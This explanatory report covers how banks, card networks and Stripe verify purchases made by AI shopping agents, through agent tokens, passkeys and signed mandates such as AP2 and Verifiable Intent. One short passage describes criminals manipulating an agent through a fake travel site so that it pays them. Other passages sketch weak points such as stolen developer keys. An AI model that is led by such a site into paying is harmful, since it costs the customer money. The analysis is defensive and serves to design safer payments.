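# How Banks, Merchants and Payment Networks Check Purchases Made by AI Agents

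## How a card payment works and what changes when software does the buying

An AI shopping agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that looks for goods or services on a customer's instructions and often pays for them too. Meta's Muse, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT all have versions that do this. An agent-initiated transaction is a purchase that the agent submits for a customer, whether or not the customer looked at the final basket first. The agent developer is the company that builds or runs the agent. Most consumer agents pay by card, and the card system's defences against fraud developed around a person using a keyboard or phone. Following a payment made by a person helps show which of those defences depend on the person.

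### One payment, from checkout to chargeback

Suppose a customer wants to fly to Lisbon on 8 May and back on 12 May, finds a fare of $480 on an airline's website and pays with a credit card. The airline is the merchant. The bank that gave the customer the card is the issuer, and it approves or declines each payment. The airline also has a bank or processor, the acquirer, which takes card payments on its behalf. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages between the acquirer and the issuer and writes the rules that both agree to follow. American Express often acts as both network and issuer.

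The customer types the card number, expiry date and security code into the airline's page. This is called a card-not-present payment. No terminal reads the chip, so anyone who has copied the card details can try to use them. The airline therefore screens the order for fraud, and it can also ask the issuer to check who is making the purchase. This check is called authentication, and the card industry's protocol for doing it online is 3-D Secure. According to the law firm FBT Gibbons, the issuer's server analyses up to 150 data elements, including the browser's configuration, the rough location of the internet address and signs of how the person is using the device. If the risk looks low, the payment proceeds and the customer notices nothing. Otherwise the issuer sets a challenge, such as a one-time code sent by text message. In Europe and the UK, a legal rule called strong customer authentication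 requires payers to prove their identity with two independent factors, though it has exemptions.

The next step is authorisation, which covers two permissions. Customer authorisation is the customer's consent to the purchase. When a customer clicks "pay" on a page that shows the flight, the dates and the price, that consent is so clear that nobody needs a separate record of it. Issuer approval is the bank's agreement to the payment. The acquirer sends a request through the network, and the issuer checks that the card is valid, that there is enough credit and that the payment does not look like fraud, then replies within seconds.

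Approval reserves $480 of the customer's credit but moves no money. The airline then submits the finished transaction. Settlement follows over the next day or so, when the issuer pays the acquirer through the network and the acquirer pays the airline, less fees. Weeks later the customer may still dispute the charge, for example because the flight never left or a stranger used the card. If the issuer pursues the complaint, it can start a chargeback, which takes the $480 back from the airline's side. The airline can contest the chargeback with evidence.

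Chargebacks come from card rules, and not every payment method has them. Coinbase's x402 protocol, for example, lets an agent pay a website in stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency. Those payments settle instantly, and FBT Gibbons notes that the protocol gives consumers no right to reverse them.

A token is a number that stands in for the real card number. If the customer saves the card with the airline, the airline can store a token that works only there, so a thief who copies it gains little. The networks now apply the same idea to agents through agent tokens, each of which a single agent may use within set rules.

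### Why an agent's purchase fits neither class of card payment

Card networks classify payments by who initiates them. In a cardholder-initiated transaction, the customer takes part at the moment of payment, as in the Lisbon booking above. In a merchant-initiated transaction, such as a gym's monthly fee, the merchant charges a stored card later with the customer's earlier permission. Because the customer takes no part in the later charge, the networks want proof that the customer took part in an earlier one. According to FBT Gibbons, Mastercard's rules require the later charge to carry a Trace ID, an identifier from the original payment that the customer made in person or online. Visa's equivalent is the Original Transaction Identifier.

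The customer could instead have an agent book the flight. In March, the customer tells it to "book a return flight to Lisbon, 8 to 12 May, at most $500". Every fare that day is above $500, so the agent keeps looking. Eleven days later, while the customer is asleep, an airline the customer has never used drops its fare to $480, and the agent buys the ticket.

The airline cannot treat this as a merchant-initiated transaction because it has no earlier payment from this customer, and so no identifier to link back to. The airline also didn't start the payment under a standing permission, but received an order from software acting for a customer it doesn't know. A saved card from a previous trip would supply some history, but the customer agreed to that purchase, and perhaps to the airline keeping the card, not to a new flight whenever an agent asks for one.

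The purchase doesn't fit the cardholder-initiated category either, because the cardholder is in bed when it happens. If the issuer checks the session, it finds an internet address in a data centre, no typing rhythm and no touch on a screen, so it is likely to set a challenge. An agent with access to the customer's messages could presumably read a code sent there and enter it, so FBT Gibbons goes too far in concluding that no agent can pass a challenge. But the code is meant to show that the customer is present, and it doesn't show that if an agent enters it.

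The payment becomes harder to classify as more time passes between the customer's instruction and the agent's purchase. If the customer had been watching when the agent found the fare and had confirmed it with a fingerprint, the payment would have counted as cardholder-initiated. It fits no existing class because the agent bought the fare later and was free to choose the merchant.

According to FBT Gibbons, Visa's public rules as of April 2026 expressly cover payments made by AI agents. They require identity verification to Visa's specifications and the use of a token issued for the purpose, but they do not create a third class of payment. The firm found no such language in Mastercard's public transaction rules; Mastercard set its requirements in product programmes instead. The firm prepared its article with the help of generative AI. Visa also revises its rules regularly, so the details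 may have changed since April.

### Three kinds of agent purchase

How much of this matters in practice depends on what the customer has handed over.

In the most cautious arrangement, the agent fills the basket and the customer approves it. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, works this way. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase and says that agents pay without access to the customer's actual card details. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the customer reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. For the Lisbon trip, the customer would get a prompt on their phone showing the $480 fare. If they are asleep, the fare may be gone by morning. Steele adds that OpenAI expects customers to delegate more over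 time.

Alternatively, the agent buys alone within limits that the customer has set, such as a price ceiling, a date range or a type of merchant. The overnight Lisbon purchase works this way, as do some business purchases. American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* describes Agent Pay for Machines, a Mastercard service through which a small firm's agent might buy a web domain and pay for hosting within a budget. The limits replace the customer's final check of the basket, but they can only prevent problems that someone anticipated when setting them.

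The third arrangement needs no cooperation from anyone in the payment chain. The customer gives the agent a card number, and the agent types it into the airline's website through a browser. The airline receives the same fields that a human shopper would fill in, and the payment need not show that an agent was involved or what the customer asked for. In a September 2026 report, a group of banks including NatWest, ING and Bank of America singled out this practice as a risk (Reuters coverage in The Express Tribune, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks*, 2026). The banks want disclosure to be required when an agent takes part in a transaction.

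Real products don't fit neatly into these categories, because who approves a purchase is separate from how the agent reaches the checkout. Muse, Grok and an assistant called Instinct use shops' ordinary web pages, but Konrad (2026) reported in *Data* that all three pay through Link, the digital wallet of the payment processor Stripe. An agent using an airline's website may therefore be paying with something safer than the customer's own card number, and the airline cannot easily tell.

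### How much agents actually buy

In September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, its first attempt at agent shopping, which let American users buy from Etsy and Shopify sellers without leaving ChatGPT. Few sellers joined. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* reports that on 3 March 2026 Shopify's president told investors that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools. OpenAI removed the feature the next day, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*.

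OpenAI's stated reason, given on 24 March in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), was that the initial version lacked flexibility. It said merchants would now use their own checkouts while it worked on helping people find products. The reports of a March closure were therefore right about the feature, but the technical standard behind it, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, survived, and some ChatGPT orders still reach shops through it.

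Figures on agent shopping since then vary enormously, mostly because they count different things. The British department store John Lewis said in September 2026 that the share of searches coming from AI agents had grown roughly eightfold in a year, from 0.3% to 2.5%. IADS's *John Lewis looks to harness AI agent shopping in 'difficult economy'* (2026) gives this as a share of all searches, while The News International's *UK retailer John Lewis sees 8-fold rise in AI shopping* (2026) gives it as the share of customers who use tools like ChatGPT to search for products. Both describe product searches, so the 2.5% is not a share of sales.

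The same caution applies to the American holiday numbers from Adobe, which cover people who followed a link from an AI service to a shop and made any purchases themselves. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that this traffic to retail sites rose 91% in a year and that these visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than others did. The old fraud controls work well enough for these shoppers.

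For orders that agents placed themselves, there are two useful sources, and they leave rather different impressions:

| Source | What it counted | Result, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forter | Orders placed by agents across its merchants | 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season |
| Stripe, as relayed by Landymore | Value of orders placed by agents, Black Friday to Cyber Monday | $20 million |

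The growth figure comes from Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026). Forter sells fraud-prevention tools to merchants and benefits if the subject looks urgent, and the multiple of 197 mainly reflects how little agents bought the year before. The Stripe figure gives a better sense of size. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites it from the New York Times. Stripe processed $40 billion in total over the same shopping days of 2025, so $20 million is about 0.05% of the total. The figure may leave out some agents that pay by other routes, since in October OpenAI was not yet using Link for agent purchases, but the share would still be small after any plausible correction. Stripe's head of economic research called agent shopping a three-month-old technology and said the company was happy with the growth.

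In Forter's data, the average agent order this season was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. Agents' travel orders averaged $509 over the three months from September, so a $480 flight is quite an ordinary purchase for an agent. The share of agent orders placed through shops' own web pages rose from 15% in the week of 7 September 2026 to 80% in the week of 23 November. The rest came through protocols in which the shop hands the agent a checkout. Much of the change came from Muse, which Forter first detected in the week of 21 September and which was placing 53% of all agent orders on the network by late November. Merchants who had prepared for agents that identify themselves through a protocol were, within a couple of months, dealing mostly with agents that behave like a shopper with a browser.

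Customers seem more willing to take advice from AI than to let it pay. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task and 23% trust it to handle transactions. In British research published in NatWest's *Agentic Payments and the Rise of Delegated Commerce*, 66% of respondents preferred that AI research options and present recommendations across a set of financial tasks, and 12% wanted it to decide and act. These are stated preferences about something most respondents have probably never tried, and NatWest asked about managing money generally, not only shopping. Still, they suggest that purchases with final human approval will be common for some time.

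### The four questions inside "verifying human intent"

People in payments often describe the new task as verifying human intent. The phrase runs together four questions, which need different evidence.

The airline's order for the Lisbon flight may have come from Muse, from a program that someone wrote at home, or from a script that tests stolen cards. Checks on which agent is acting, who operates it and whom it represents are called "know your agent" checks, after the "know your customer" checks that banks run on people.

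A thief can use a genuine agent to buy things with someone else's card. Recognising the software does not rule this out, so the airline or the issuer needs some link between the session and the cardholder to establish whom the agent is acting for.

The customer asked the agent for "a return flight to Lisbon, 8 to 12 May, at most $500". Those words are stored in a chat history on the agent developer's servers, so neither the airline nor the card issuer can see what the agent was told unless someone passes the request on.

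A check on price alone would pass a $480 fare because it is under the customer's limit. It would also pass a $480 ticket that leaves on 9 May or a one-way ticket, neither of which matches the instruction. Some purchases are hard to judge even with the full instruction. If a suitcase costs another $45, the trip comes to $525, and the customer never said whether the limit included luggage.

A misdirected purchase occurs when an agent has permission to buy but buys something the customer did not want. FBT Gibbons gives the example of a customer who asks for a replacement filter and gets the wrong one at double the price. No stranger is involved, and every identity check could pass. By contrast, when a thief uses a stolen card through a genuine agent, the purchase may match the instruction exactly, because the thief gave the instruction.

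When a person books the flight by hand, one click settles almost all of this, because the buyer, the instruction and the approval are in the same place. When an agent books it, the evidence is split among several companies. The agent developer has the instruction, the airline has the itinerary, and the issuer knows the cardholder and the account's history but ordinarily sees little of the purchase beyond the amount and the merchant. If the agent bought the wrong ticket, the one that leaves on 9 May, the issuer would see the same $480 payment to an airline as it would for the right one.

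## Giving the agent a payment credential of its own

The issuer could check that $480 flight more easily if the number it received showed that an agent was paying, and if the number worked for nothing else. Visa, Mastercard and Stripe have each built agent tokens, or something close to them, with roughly this aim. All three schemes let the agent pay without giving the shop the customer's real card number, but they differ in who sets the limits, who enforces them and who can tell that an agent is involved.

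### Visa Intelligent Commerce, step by step

Visa Intelligent Commerce is a set of services for agents that pay by card. Agent companies can connect to it directly or through the Visa Acceptance Platform, which Visa runs for merchants. Visa's developer guide for connecting through the platform, *Intelligent Commerce* (2025), covers a pilot, so Visa may have changed some details since.

Visa first decides whether to admit the company behind the agent. The company moves from test data to a certification stage and then to live payments, and Visa must approve each move. A smaller developer can go through an intermediary, which Visa calls an agent enabler. To register the developer, the enabler supplies its legal name, website, city, country and contact email, plus either a tax or business number or its acquirer's details. A compulsory setting marks the developer as an AI agent. Companies must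 also join Visa's agent registry, which lets Visa check the agent's digital signature whenever the agent asks for payment details. These checks connect the software to a real business, but Visa lists no test of how reliably the agent follows a shopper's instructions.

The customer then gives the agent a card. The agent company has to confirm that Visa can turn that type of card into a token, and the agent sends Visa the customer's phone number, an identifier such as an email address, and details of the device. Visa creates the token but leaves it pending, because nobody has yet shown that the card belongs to the person who entered it.

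The issuer makes that decision. It can accept the pairing of card and device straight away or challenge the customer with a code sent by text, email or online banking, a confirmation in the bank's app, or a phone call. Once the issuer is satisfied, the customer creates a passkey, a cryptographic key that the customer unlocks on the device, typically with a fingerprint or face scan. Visa ties the passkey to one device and one card.

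On later purchases with the same device and card, the passkey removes the need for another identity check by the issuer, though the issuer still approves or declines each payment. Skipping that check makes checkout quicker, but security then depends heavily on the first check. A thief who had the card details and had taken over the victim's phone number could receive the text code, create a passkey on the thief's own phone, and pass authentication on every later purchase.

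The customer can now ask the agent to buy something. The agent turns the request into an instruction and sends it to Visa with the result of an identity check on the customer. Visa requires the instruction to include a maximum amount, an expiry time and a description. It can also include a preferred merchant, a quantity and the customer's prompt. For the Lisbon trip, the instruction might contain a maximum of $500, an expiry time and the description "return flight to Lisbon, 8 to 12 May". Visa gives the instruction a reference number, which the agent needs for every later step.

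To pay, the agent sends that reference number back with the exact total and the merchant's name, web address and country. Product details are optional here too. Visa compares this request with the customer's instruction, and later compares the merchant's payment request with the credential it released. Basis Theory, which handles card credentials for agent developers, offers a version of this step. Its documentation shows the agent getting back a card number, an expiry date and a security code. The agent can type these into an ordinary guest checkout, so the airline doesn't have to change its site.

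Visa's pilot guide requires the customer to choose one of the options the agent found before Visa releases the credential. But the release request has no field for proof of that choice, so Visa seems to take the agent company's word for it. An agent that chose the Lisbon ticket overnight without asking the customer could presumably still get the credential, as long as the fare was under the ceiling.

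The other weak part is identifying the merchant. Limiting a credential to one merchant works only if Visa can recognise that merchant when the charge arrives. The agent knows the airline by its name and website, but the acquirer's payment request carries a different identifier. In its overview of the service, Visa says "a mechanism must be available" to link the two, but doesn't describe one. Visa wrote that page while the product was still in development and may have solved the problem since. Travel purchases are especially hard to match because a ticket agency may sell the seat while the airline may take the payment.

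### Mastercard's Agentic Tokens

Mastercard launched its Agent Pay programme in April 2025. It promised to register and verify agents before they could pay, and said that consumers, issuers and merchants would all be able to recognise an agent's transaction (Mastercard, 2025). In October, its chief digital officer set out the Agent Pay Acceptance Framework, which covers the merchant's side, in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025).

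Much as Visa does, Mastercard first registers the agent and gives it a unique identity. The agent then pays with an Agentic Token, which includes changing cryptographic data so that a copied number alone is of little use. Customers confirm their identity with a fingerprint or face scan through Mastercard's own passkeys. Mastercard (2026) says the tokens give issuers "full visibility and control", but it gives much less detail than Visa about how a bank verifies a customer who enrols a card.

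Mastercard leaves more of the checking to the merchant. A shop that wants to do the minimum can have its content delivery network, the outside company that serves its web pages, verify the agent's signature. The agent then fills in the shop's normal payment form with a version of the token that fits the usual card fields. A shop that does more integration work can also receive what Fourez calls purchase intent data, which includes the contents of the basket, the transaction limits and the period when the permission is valid.

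In Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce*, a testing guide for merchants, the more advanced shops check that the payment data has a valid signature and matches the credential the agent presents. At the most advanced level, the shop's system should also reject a purchase that falls outside the customer's constraints. The airline has the itinerary, so it could in principle notice that the ticket leaves on the wrong day, but it would need the customer's dates in a form its software can read. Mastercard has a separate record for this, called Verifiable Intent.

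### Stripe's Shared Payment Token

Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, lets an agent pay a seller with a customer's card. The customer gives the card to the agent's app, and the agent keeps it in its Stripe account. For each purchase, the agent creates a Shared Payment Token, which lets one seller charge the card up to a maximum amount until a set time. In Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent sets the maximum to the cart's total and can add an identifier for that cart. The seller requests payment through Stripe and never receives the full card number.

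The seller learns a fair amount about the buyer. The sample record in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* includes the agent's business profile, the cardholder's name, the card's brand and last four digits, and the limits on the token, which expires after 24 hours in this sample. Stripe may also send the seller risk scores for a stolen card, card testing (small purchases used to find out which stolen card numbers work), a bot or a likely fraudulent dispute, each with a recommendation to block or continue. The seller then decides whether to take the payment, and the issuer approves or declines it.

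Visa records a spending limit that the customer has confirmed and holds the agent to it. With Stripe's Shared Payment Token, the agent sets the limits itself after choosing what to buy. These limits protect the customer from the seller and from anyone who steals the token, but they don't restrain the agent.

Stripe has since added features that narrow this difference. According to American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*, Stripe can now obtain an agent token from Visa or Mastercard, limited to what the customer asked for, and use it alongside Stripe's own token. Stripe also runs Link, the wallet Muse, Grok and Instinct use to pay. According to Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, the customer gets a notification and approves each request, and Link then gives the agent either a Shared Payment Token or a one-time card number. Stripe plans to let customers set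 spending limits and decide when an agent can skip approval.

### What each token is tied to, and who can cancel it

| | Visa | Mastercard | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Registered company or its intermediary | Registered agent | Agent's Stripe account |
| Merchant | Agent names it when requesting the credential | No lock described | One seller |
| Amount | Customer's ceiling, then the exact total | Transaction limits | Maximum set by the agent |
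| Time | Expiry of the instruction | Validity period | Expiry set by the agent |
| Who can cancel | Customer, through the agent; issuer can delete the passkey | Not described | Agent |
| Can the issuer see an agent? | Yes | Yes | Probably only with a network's agent token behind it |
| Can the merchant see an agent? | If it checks the agent's signature | If it checks the agent's signature | Yes, from the agent's profile |

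A customer who has stopped trusting an agent will want to cancel its access without its help. None of the three companies makes a way to do this easy to find. Under Visa's scheme, the agent sends the cancellation, which must include evidence of the customer's identity. That requirement stops a stranger from cancelling, but relying on the agent is awkward if its software is the problem. Another route is through the bank, because Visa lets issuers delete a customer's passkey after fraud or the closure of an account. Stripe lets the agent revoke a token at any time, after which the seller can't charge it.

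Fourez doesn't cover cancellation, but an issuer can presumably suspend an Agentic Token without replacing the card. Agentic Tokens build on the tokens that Mastercard already uses for contactless phone payments and saved cards, which issuers can ordinarily suspend that way.

Merchants can't recognize an agent as easily as issuers can. The Visa and Mastercard credentials fit ordinary card fields, so they work even at shops that have done nothing to prepare, where they look like any other card. To identify the agent, a merchant has to look for a signature in the agent's web traffic. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes how to do this for agents Visa has approved.

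### Thefts and mistakes that the limits catch

Suppose a criminal breaks into the airline's systems after the Lisbon booking and copies the number the agent used. If it were the customer's ordinary card number, the criminal could try it at other shops until somebody noticed. But Visa released this number for $480 at one airline, so an attempt to buy a laptop elsewhere should fail. Stripe's token gives similar protection, because the airline never had the card number and no other seller can charge the token.

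A break-in at the agent developer is more serious, because the developer can request new credentials. If a thief took only the stored tokens, Visa should refuse to release any credentials, because the thief would lack the key that signs the agent's requests. But a thief who controlled the developer's servers might also have that key, and could then spend against any instructions customers had left open, up to their spending limits. Creating a new instruction would still require the customer's passkey. With Stripe's basic token, the agent sets the limits, so the same thief could presumably issue tokens for any stored card until Stripe or the developer noticed.

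A ceiling protects the customer more the closer it is to the expected price. The sample instruction in Visa's guide uses a ceiling of $10,000 as a placeholder for programmers, but a customer in a hurry might choose a similarly loose one.

The limits also catch some honest mistakes. If the airline adds the $45 suitcase to the fare, the new total of $525 is above the customer's ceiling and the payment should fail. The customer might have been glad to pay for the bag, but it's better for the agent to ask than to guess. Another common worry with automated software is that an agent will retry after an error and pay twice. Stripe tracks how much the seller has taken and deactivates the token when it reaches the limit, so a second charge on the same token fails. This wouldn't prevent a double payment if the agent issued a second token. Visa's guide doesn't specify whether the ceiling applies to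 each charge or to all of them together.

Criminals may also manipulate agents into placing risky orders, as Stripe's *Introducing the Agentic Commerce Suite* warns. A fake travel site offering a $480 fare to Lisbon, for example, might convince the agent that it is genuine. The customer never named an airline, so the agent supplies the merchant's name, and Visa releases a credential that works at the fake site. The merchant limit doesn't stop the payment, because the fake site is the merchant the credential allows, but the ceiling limits the loss to $500.

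The ticket for 9 May also gets through. It satisfies every limit on the token because it costs $480, a genuine airline sells it, and a registered agent buys it for the right customer before the deadline. Visa holds a description of the trip, but the agent doesn't have to send the flight details when it requests the credential, and Visa doesn't explain how it would compare that text with an itinerary. Stripe's limit wouldn't catch the error either, because the agent sets the maximum to match the basket, even if the basket contains the wrong ticket.

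Stripe, which sells this technology, reports in *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce* that fraud rates have been "near zero" since it launched its suite of agent tools with retailers including Coach, Kate Spade and Ashley Furniture. This early evidence is encouraging, but agents still buy very little, and criminals have had little reason to target them. An agent's mistake, such as buying a ticket for the wrong day, would not normally count as fraud.

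### Agents that type in the real card number

All of these protections depend on the agent requesting a token, which it doesn't need if the customer has given it the real card number. The developer needs no approval from Visa or Mastercard to build an agent that types the number into payment forms. The issuer has no enrolment step at which to check the device, and the only spending limit is the card's credit limit.

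A payment made with the real card number also doesn't show that an agent was involved. Visa's marker for AI agents is tied to the company that requested the token, and a real card number has no requester. If the airline saves the card and replaces the number with its own token, the record will show the airline as the requester. Neither network says this, but it follows from how the tokens work. The issuer may still find the session suspicious, and the airline may notice how the visitor moves through its pages, but both would be guessing from behaviour.

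A one-time card number from Link falls somewhere in between. It can carry limits on amount and merchant, so a thief gains little by copying it. But when Stripe introduced the service, it listed support for the networks' agent tokens as "coming soon", so those early card numbers probably didn't identify the purchase as an agent's.

This makes it hard to say how many agents use real card numbers. Forter's count of orders placed through shops' own web pages isn't a reliable estimate, since much of that traffic came from Muse, which uses Link.

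The networks can't force every agent to use a token, but they can make it worthwhile. Fourez says Agentic Tokens improve approval rates. With Visa's passkeys, a payment can qualify for a liability shift, in which the issuer takes on certain fraud losses that would otherwise fall on the merchant. Most of these benefits go to merchants and to developers whose agents' payments would otherwise be declined. A hobbyist whose agent can already pay by typing in a card number has little reason to register.

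### Pilots and services in use

Both card networks have announced large numbers of partners, but they say very little about how many payments agents have made. Visa counted more than 100 partners in December 2025, according to TechInformed's *Visa opens one integration for AI agent payments*. More than 30 of them were building in its test environment, and more than 20 agents and enablers were connecting directly. Wang's *Visa Launches AI Agent Developer SDK for Payments* puts the number of completed agent payments in the hundreds. A personal blog post is weak evidence, but the figure would be plausible for a pilot.

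Agentic Ready is Visa's main test programme for banks. Participating banks use live cards at real merchants to test enrolment, tokens, authentication and approval. In April 2026, Visa (2026) said the programme was running with more than 20 partners in the UK and Europe and would extend to at least 85 in Asia Pacific and Latin America. It also said agents were already making live payments in the United States.

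The European tests then moved from shops that Visa controlled to independent ones. In July, Visa (2026) named 31 issuers that had completed live purchases, including Barclays, HSBC UK, ING and Revolut. The four merchants it named were lastminute.com, Frasers, Cleverbridge and BrickDepot. Passkeys secured every transaction. Visa did not say how many purchases were made, so each issuer may have completed only one. The chief executive of lastminute.com, which sells trips like the one in the Lisbon example, called this a pilot and said these were "early days".

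Mastercard's tests in Latin America and the Caribbean were similar. In March 2026, Mastercard (2026) named 17 banks and processors that had completed live payments for goods such as groceries, books and make-up. The tests took place in "controlled environments", and everyone in the payment chain could see that an agent was involved. Mastercard also gave no total number of payments. An executive at the Mexican bank Banamex said it had tested "an agent initiated transaction", which may mean a single purchase. Mastercard said that nearly all issuers in Latin America could already support its agent tokens, but that measures readiness rather than use.

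In the United States, too, access to Agent Pay is not evidence that cardholders use it. PaymentsJournal reported a plan to offer the service first to Mastercard customers of Citi and U.S. Bank and then to all American Mastercard holders by the 2025 holiday season.

Some services have gone beyond testing. According to American Banker, Etsy and Urban Outfitters use Stripe's tokens for agent payments. Stripe said it was already processing transactions with the networks' agent tokens, although its instructions for sellers are still labeled "private preview". A newer Visa product was still in pilot with a handful of partners, according to The Paypers' *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce Connect for agentic payments*. It lets merchants accept several agent protocols through one connection, including payments on other networks' cards.

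*Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?* (Forestell, 2026), by Visa's chief product and strategy officer, is the most recent overall account. Forestell wrote in September that more than 150 issuers were testing agent payments and that Visa had worked with more than 100 companies to connect agents, the same round figure Visa had given for its partners nine months earlier. He named two services that people could already use, Amazon's "Buy for Me" and Meta's smart autofill. Filling in a shopper's payment details is a much smaller job than choosing a flight and paying for it overnight. Forestell also wrote that the vast majority of deployments keep a person in the loop, so most customers should still get a chance to notice the wrong departure date before they pay.

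## Recording what the customer asked for

To block the purchase of the 9 May ticket, someone handling the payment needs the customer's dates in a form that software can check. A mandate, which is a digitally signed record of what the customer allowed the agent to buy, is meant to supply them. The agent presents it with the order so that the airline and the companies moving the money can compare the two. Google has published one design, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), and Mastercard worked with Google on another, Verifiable Intent.

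### Digital signatures

A digital signature relies on a pair of keys, which are long numbers that a computer generates together. The signer keeps the private key secret, often inside a phone's security chip, and gives out the public key. To sign a document, software first computes its hash, a short string derived from the text. Changing even one character of the text changes the hash. The software then uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the matching private key made the signature and that nobody has altered the document since. This check would fail if somebody raised the limit in the Lisbon customer's mandate from $500 to $900 after signing, but it can't show whether the customer read the mandate before signing it.

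### How AP2 makes and checks a mandate

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles, though one company can fill several. The shopping agent finds the product and puts the basket together, and the merchant sells the goods. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the customer's payment details and releases a token for the purchase. The merchant's payment processor takes the money. The fifth role is the trusted surface, the screen where the customer reads and approves the terms. It must run on predictable code, without a language model, so that the customer can rely on what it shows.

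AP2 has two types of mandate. The checkout mandate is for the merchant and covers what the agent may buy. The payment mandate is for the wallet, the card network and the processor, and covers how the agent may pay. Either can be closed, approving one particular basket, or open, setting conditions for a basket the agent has yet to find.

A customer who is present sees the finished basket and signs closed mandates for it, though according to the specification an ordinary web checkout can often serve the same purpose. Open mandates are for purchases made when the customer is absent, such as the Lisbon flight, where the fare drops while the customer is asleep.

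For that flight, the agent would draft two open mandates in March. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also requires it to repeat back to the customer its understanding of what to buy. The customer reads and confirms the terms on the trusted surface, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface has both mandates signed. Each mandate contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copied the file couldn't use it without the agent's private key. The mandates should also expire as soon as the task allows. Google's sample lasts an hour, but the Lisbon customer would need at least eleven days.

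When the $480 fare appears, the agent asks the airline for a checkout, and the airline signs the basket. The agent then writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for that basket and signs both with its own key. It sends the open and closed payment mandates to the wallet, which checks them, sometimes with the card network, and returns a token. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandates to the airline, which confirms that the basket is the one it signed and meets every condition the customer set. The processor confirms that the payment belongs to that basket. Signed receipts then go back to the agent, and anyone who has kept the mandates and receipts can use them as evidence in a dispute.

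A separate company, such as a wallet provider, can issue the customer a credential whose key signs the mandates. Airlines and processors then trust that company to have shown the customer the terms first. Alternatively, the agent developer can collect the customer's consent on its own screen and sign with its own key, as in the sample mandates in Google's documentation, which carry a key labelled as the agent provider's. The developer has to keep that key out of the agent's reach. Even then, counterparties have only the developer's word that the customer agreed. That may be good enough for an airline deciding whether to sell a ticket, but it is weaker evidence if the customer later says that the developer's software got the request wrong.

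### The chain from instruction to payment

A closed checkout mandate contains the airline's signed basket and a hash of it. The sample basket in AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, for a $199 pair of trainers, lists the merchant, product, quantity, total, shipping terms and a 30-day return policy. AP2's *Payment Mandate* specifies that a closed payment mandate contains the payee, the amount, the card and, as its transaction ID, the hash of the basket. It can also include a payment date and any signs of risk that the trusted surface detected.

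That shared hash links the payment to the basket. If a dishonest airline swapped the 8 May ticket for another after the agent signed, the new basket would have a different hash and the payment mandate would no longer match. Further hashes link each closed mandate to its open one, and the open payment mandate to the open checkout mandate, so nobody can combine a permission to buy flights with a payment for a laptop. Google designed AP2 to work with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for the shopping steps before payment. Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the signature from the agent's side also covers the merchant's signature, so neither side can later change the terms unnoticed.

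A technique called selective disclosure lets the chain work without every party seeing every detail. Suppose the customer would accept any of four airlines. Before the mandate is signed, the software can replace each airline's name with a hash of the name and some random text. When the agent buys from one of them, it reveals that airline's name and random text. The airline recomputes the hash and finds it in the signed mandate, but can't read the other three names. Without the random text, the airline could hash its competitors' names and look for matches. The trusted surface can also add decoy hashes so that nobody can count the alternatives. *SD-JWT-based Verifiable Digital Credentials (SD-JWT VC)* (Terbu, Fett and Campbell, 2026) describes the credential format that AP2 uses for selective disclosure.

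### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent in March 2026. It closely resembles AP2 and uses the same kind of credential, but divides the chain into three signed layers. In draft 0.1 of Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), the credential provider issues the first layer, which lasts about a year. This layer links the customer, identified for example by email address, to the last four digits of a card and to a key on the customer's device.

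The customer signs the second layer with that device key. If the customer is present, they approve the final basket, and the approval lasts about 15 minutes. If they are delegating the purchase, they sign a set of conditions and name the agent's key, and this permission lasts between 24 hours and 30 days. Only delegated purchases have a third layer, in which the agent signs one part containing the payment details for the card network and another containing the basket for the merchant. Both parts expire after about five minutes and contain the same hash.

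Verifiable Intent is stricter than AP2 about the customer's signature because the second-layer key belongs to the customer's device, never to the agent developer. A 30-day limit would easily cover the wait for the Lisbon fare.

According to Mastercard, counterparties verify the amount, payee and merchant at the time of purchase, but the product's name, brand, colour and size are included only as context. One of its examples is "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". Software can easily enforce the price and the shop, but a professional's racket could meet both conditions even if the customer were a beginner.

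Neither design is a finished standard. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, announced on 28 April that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard had contributed Verifiable Intent to its work on agents. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the group drafting the payment specifications, and members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a second group, which works on how agents prove their identity and authority (FIDO Alliance announcement). FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the two contributions as a foundation for the payments group to evaluate and develop, so the final version may differ.

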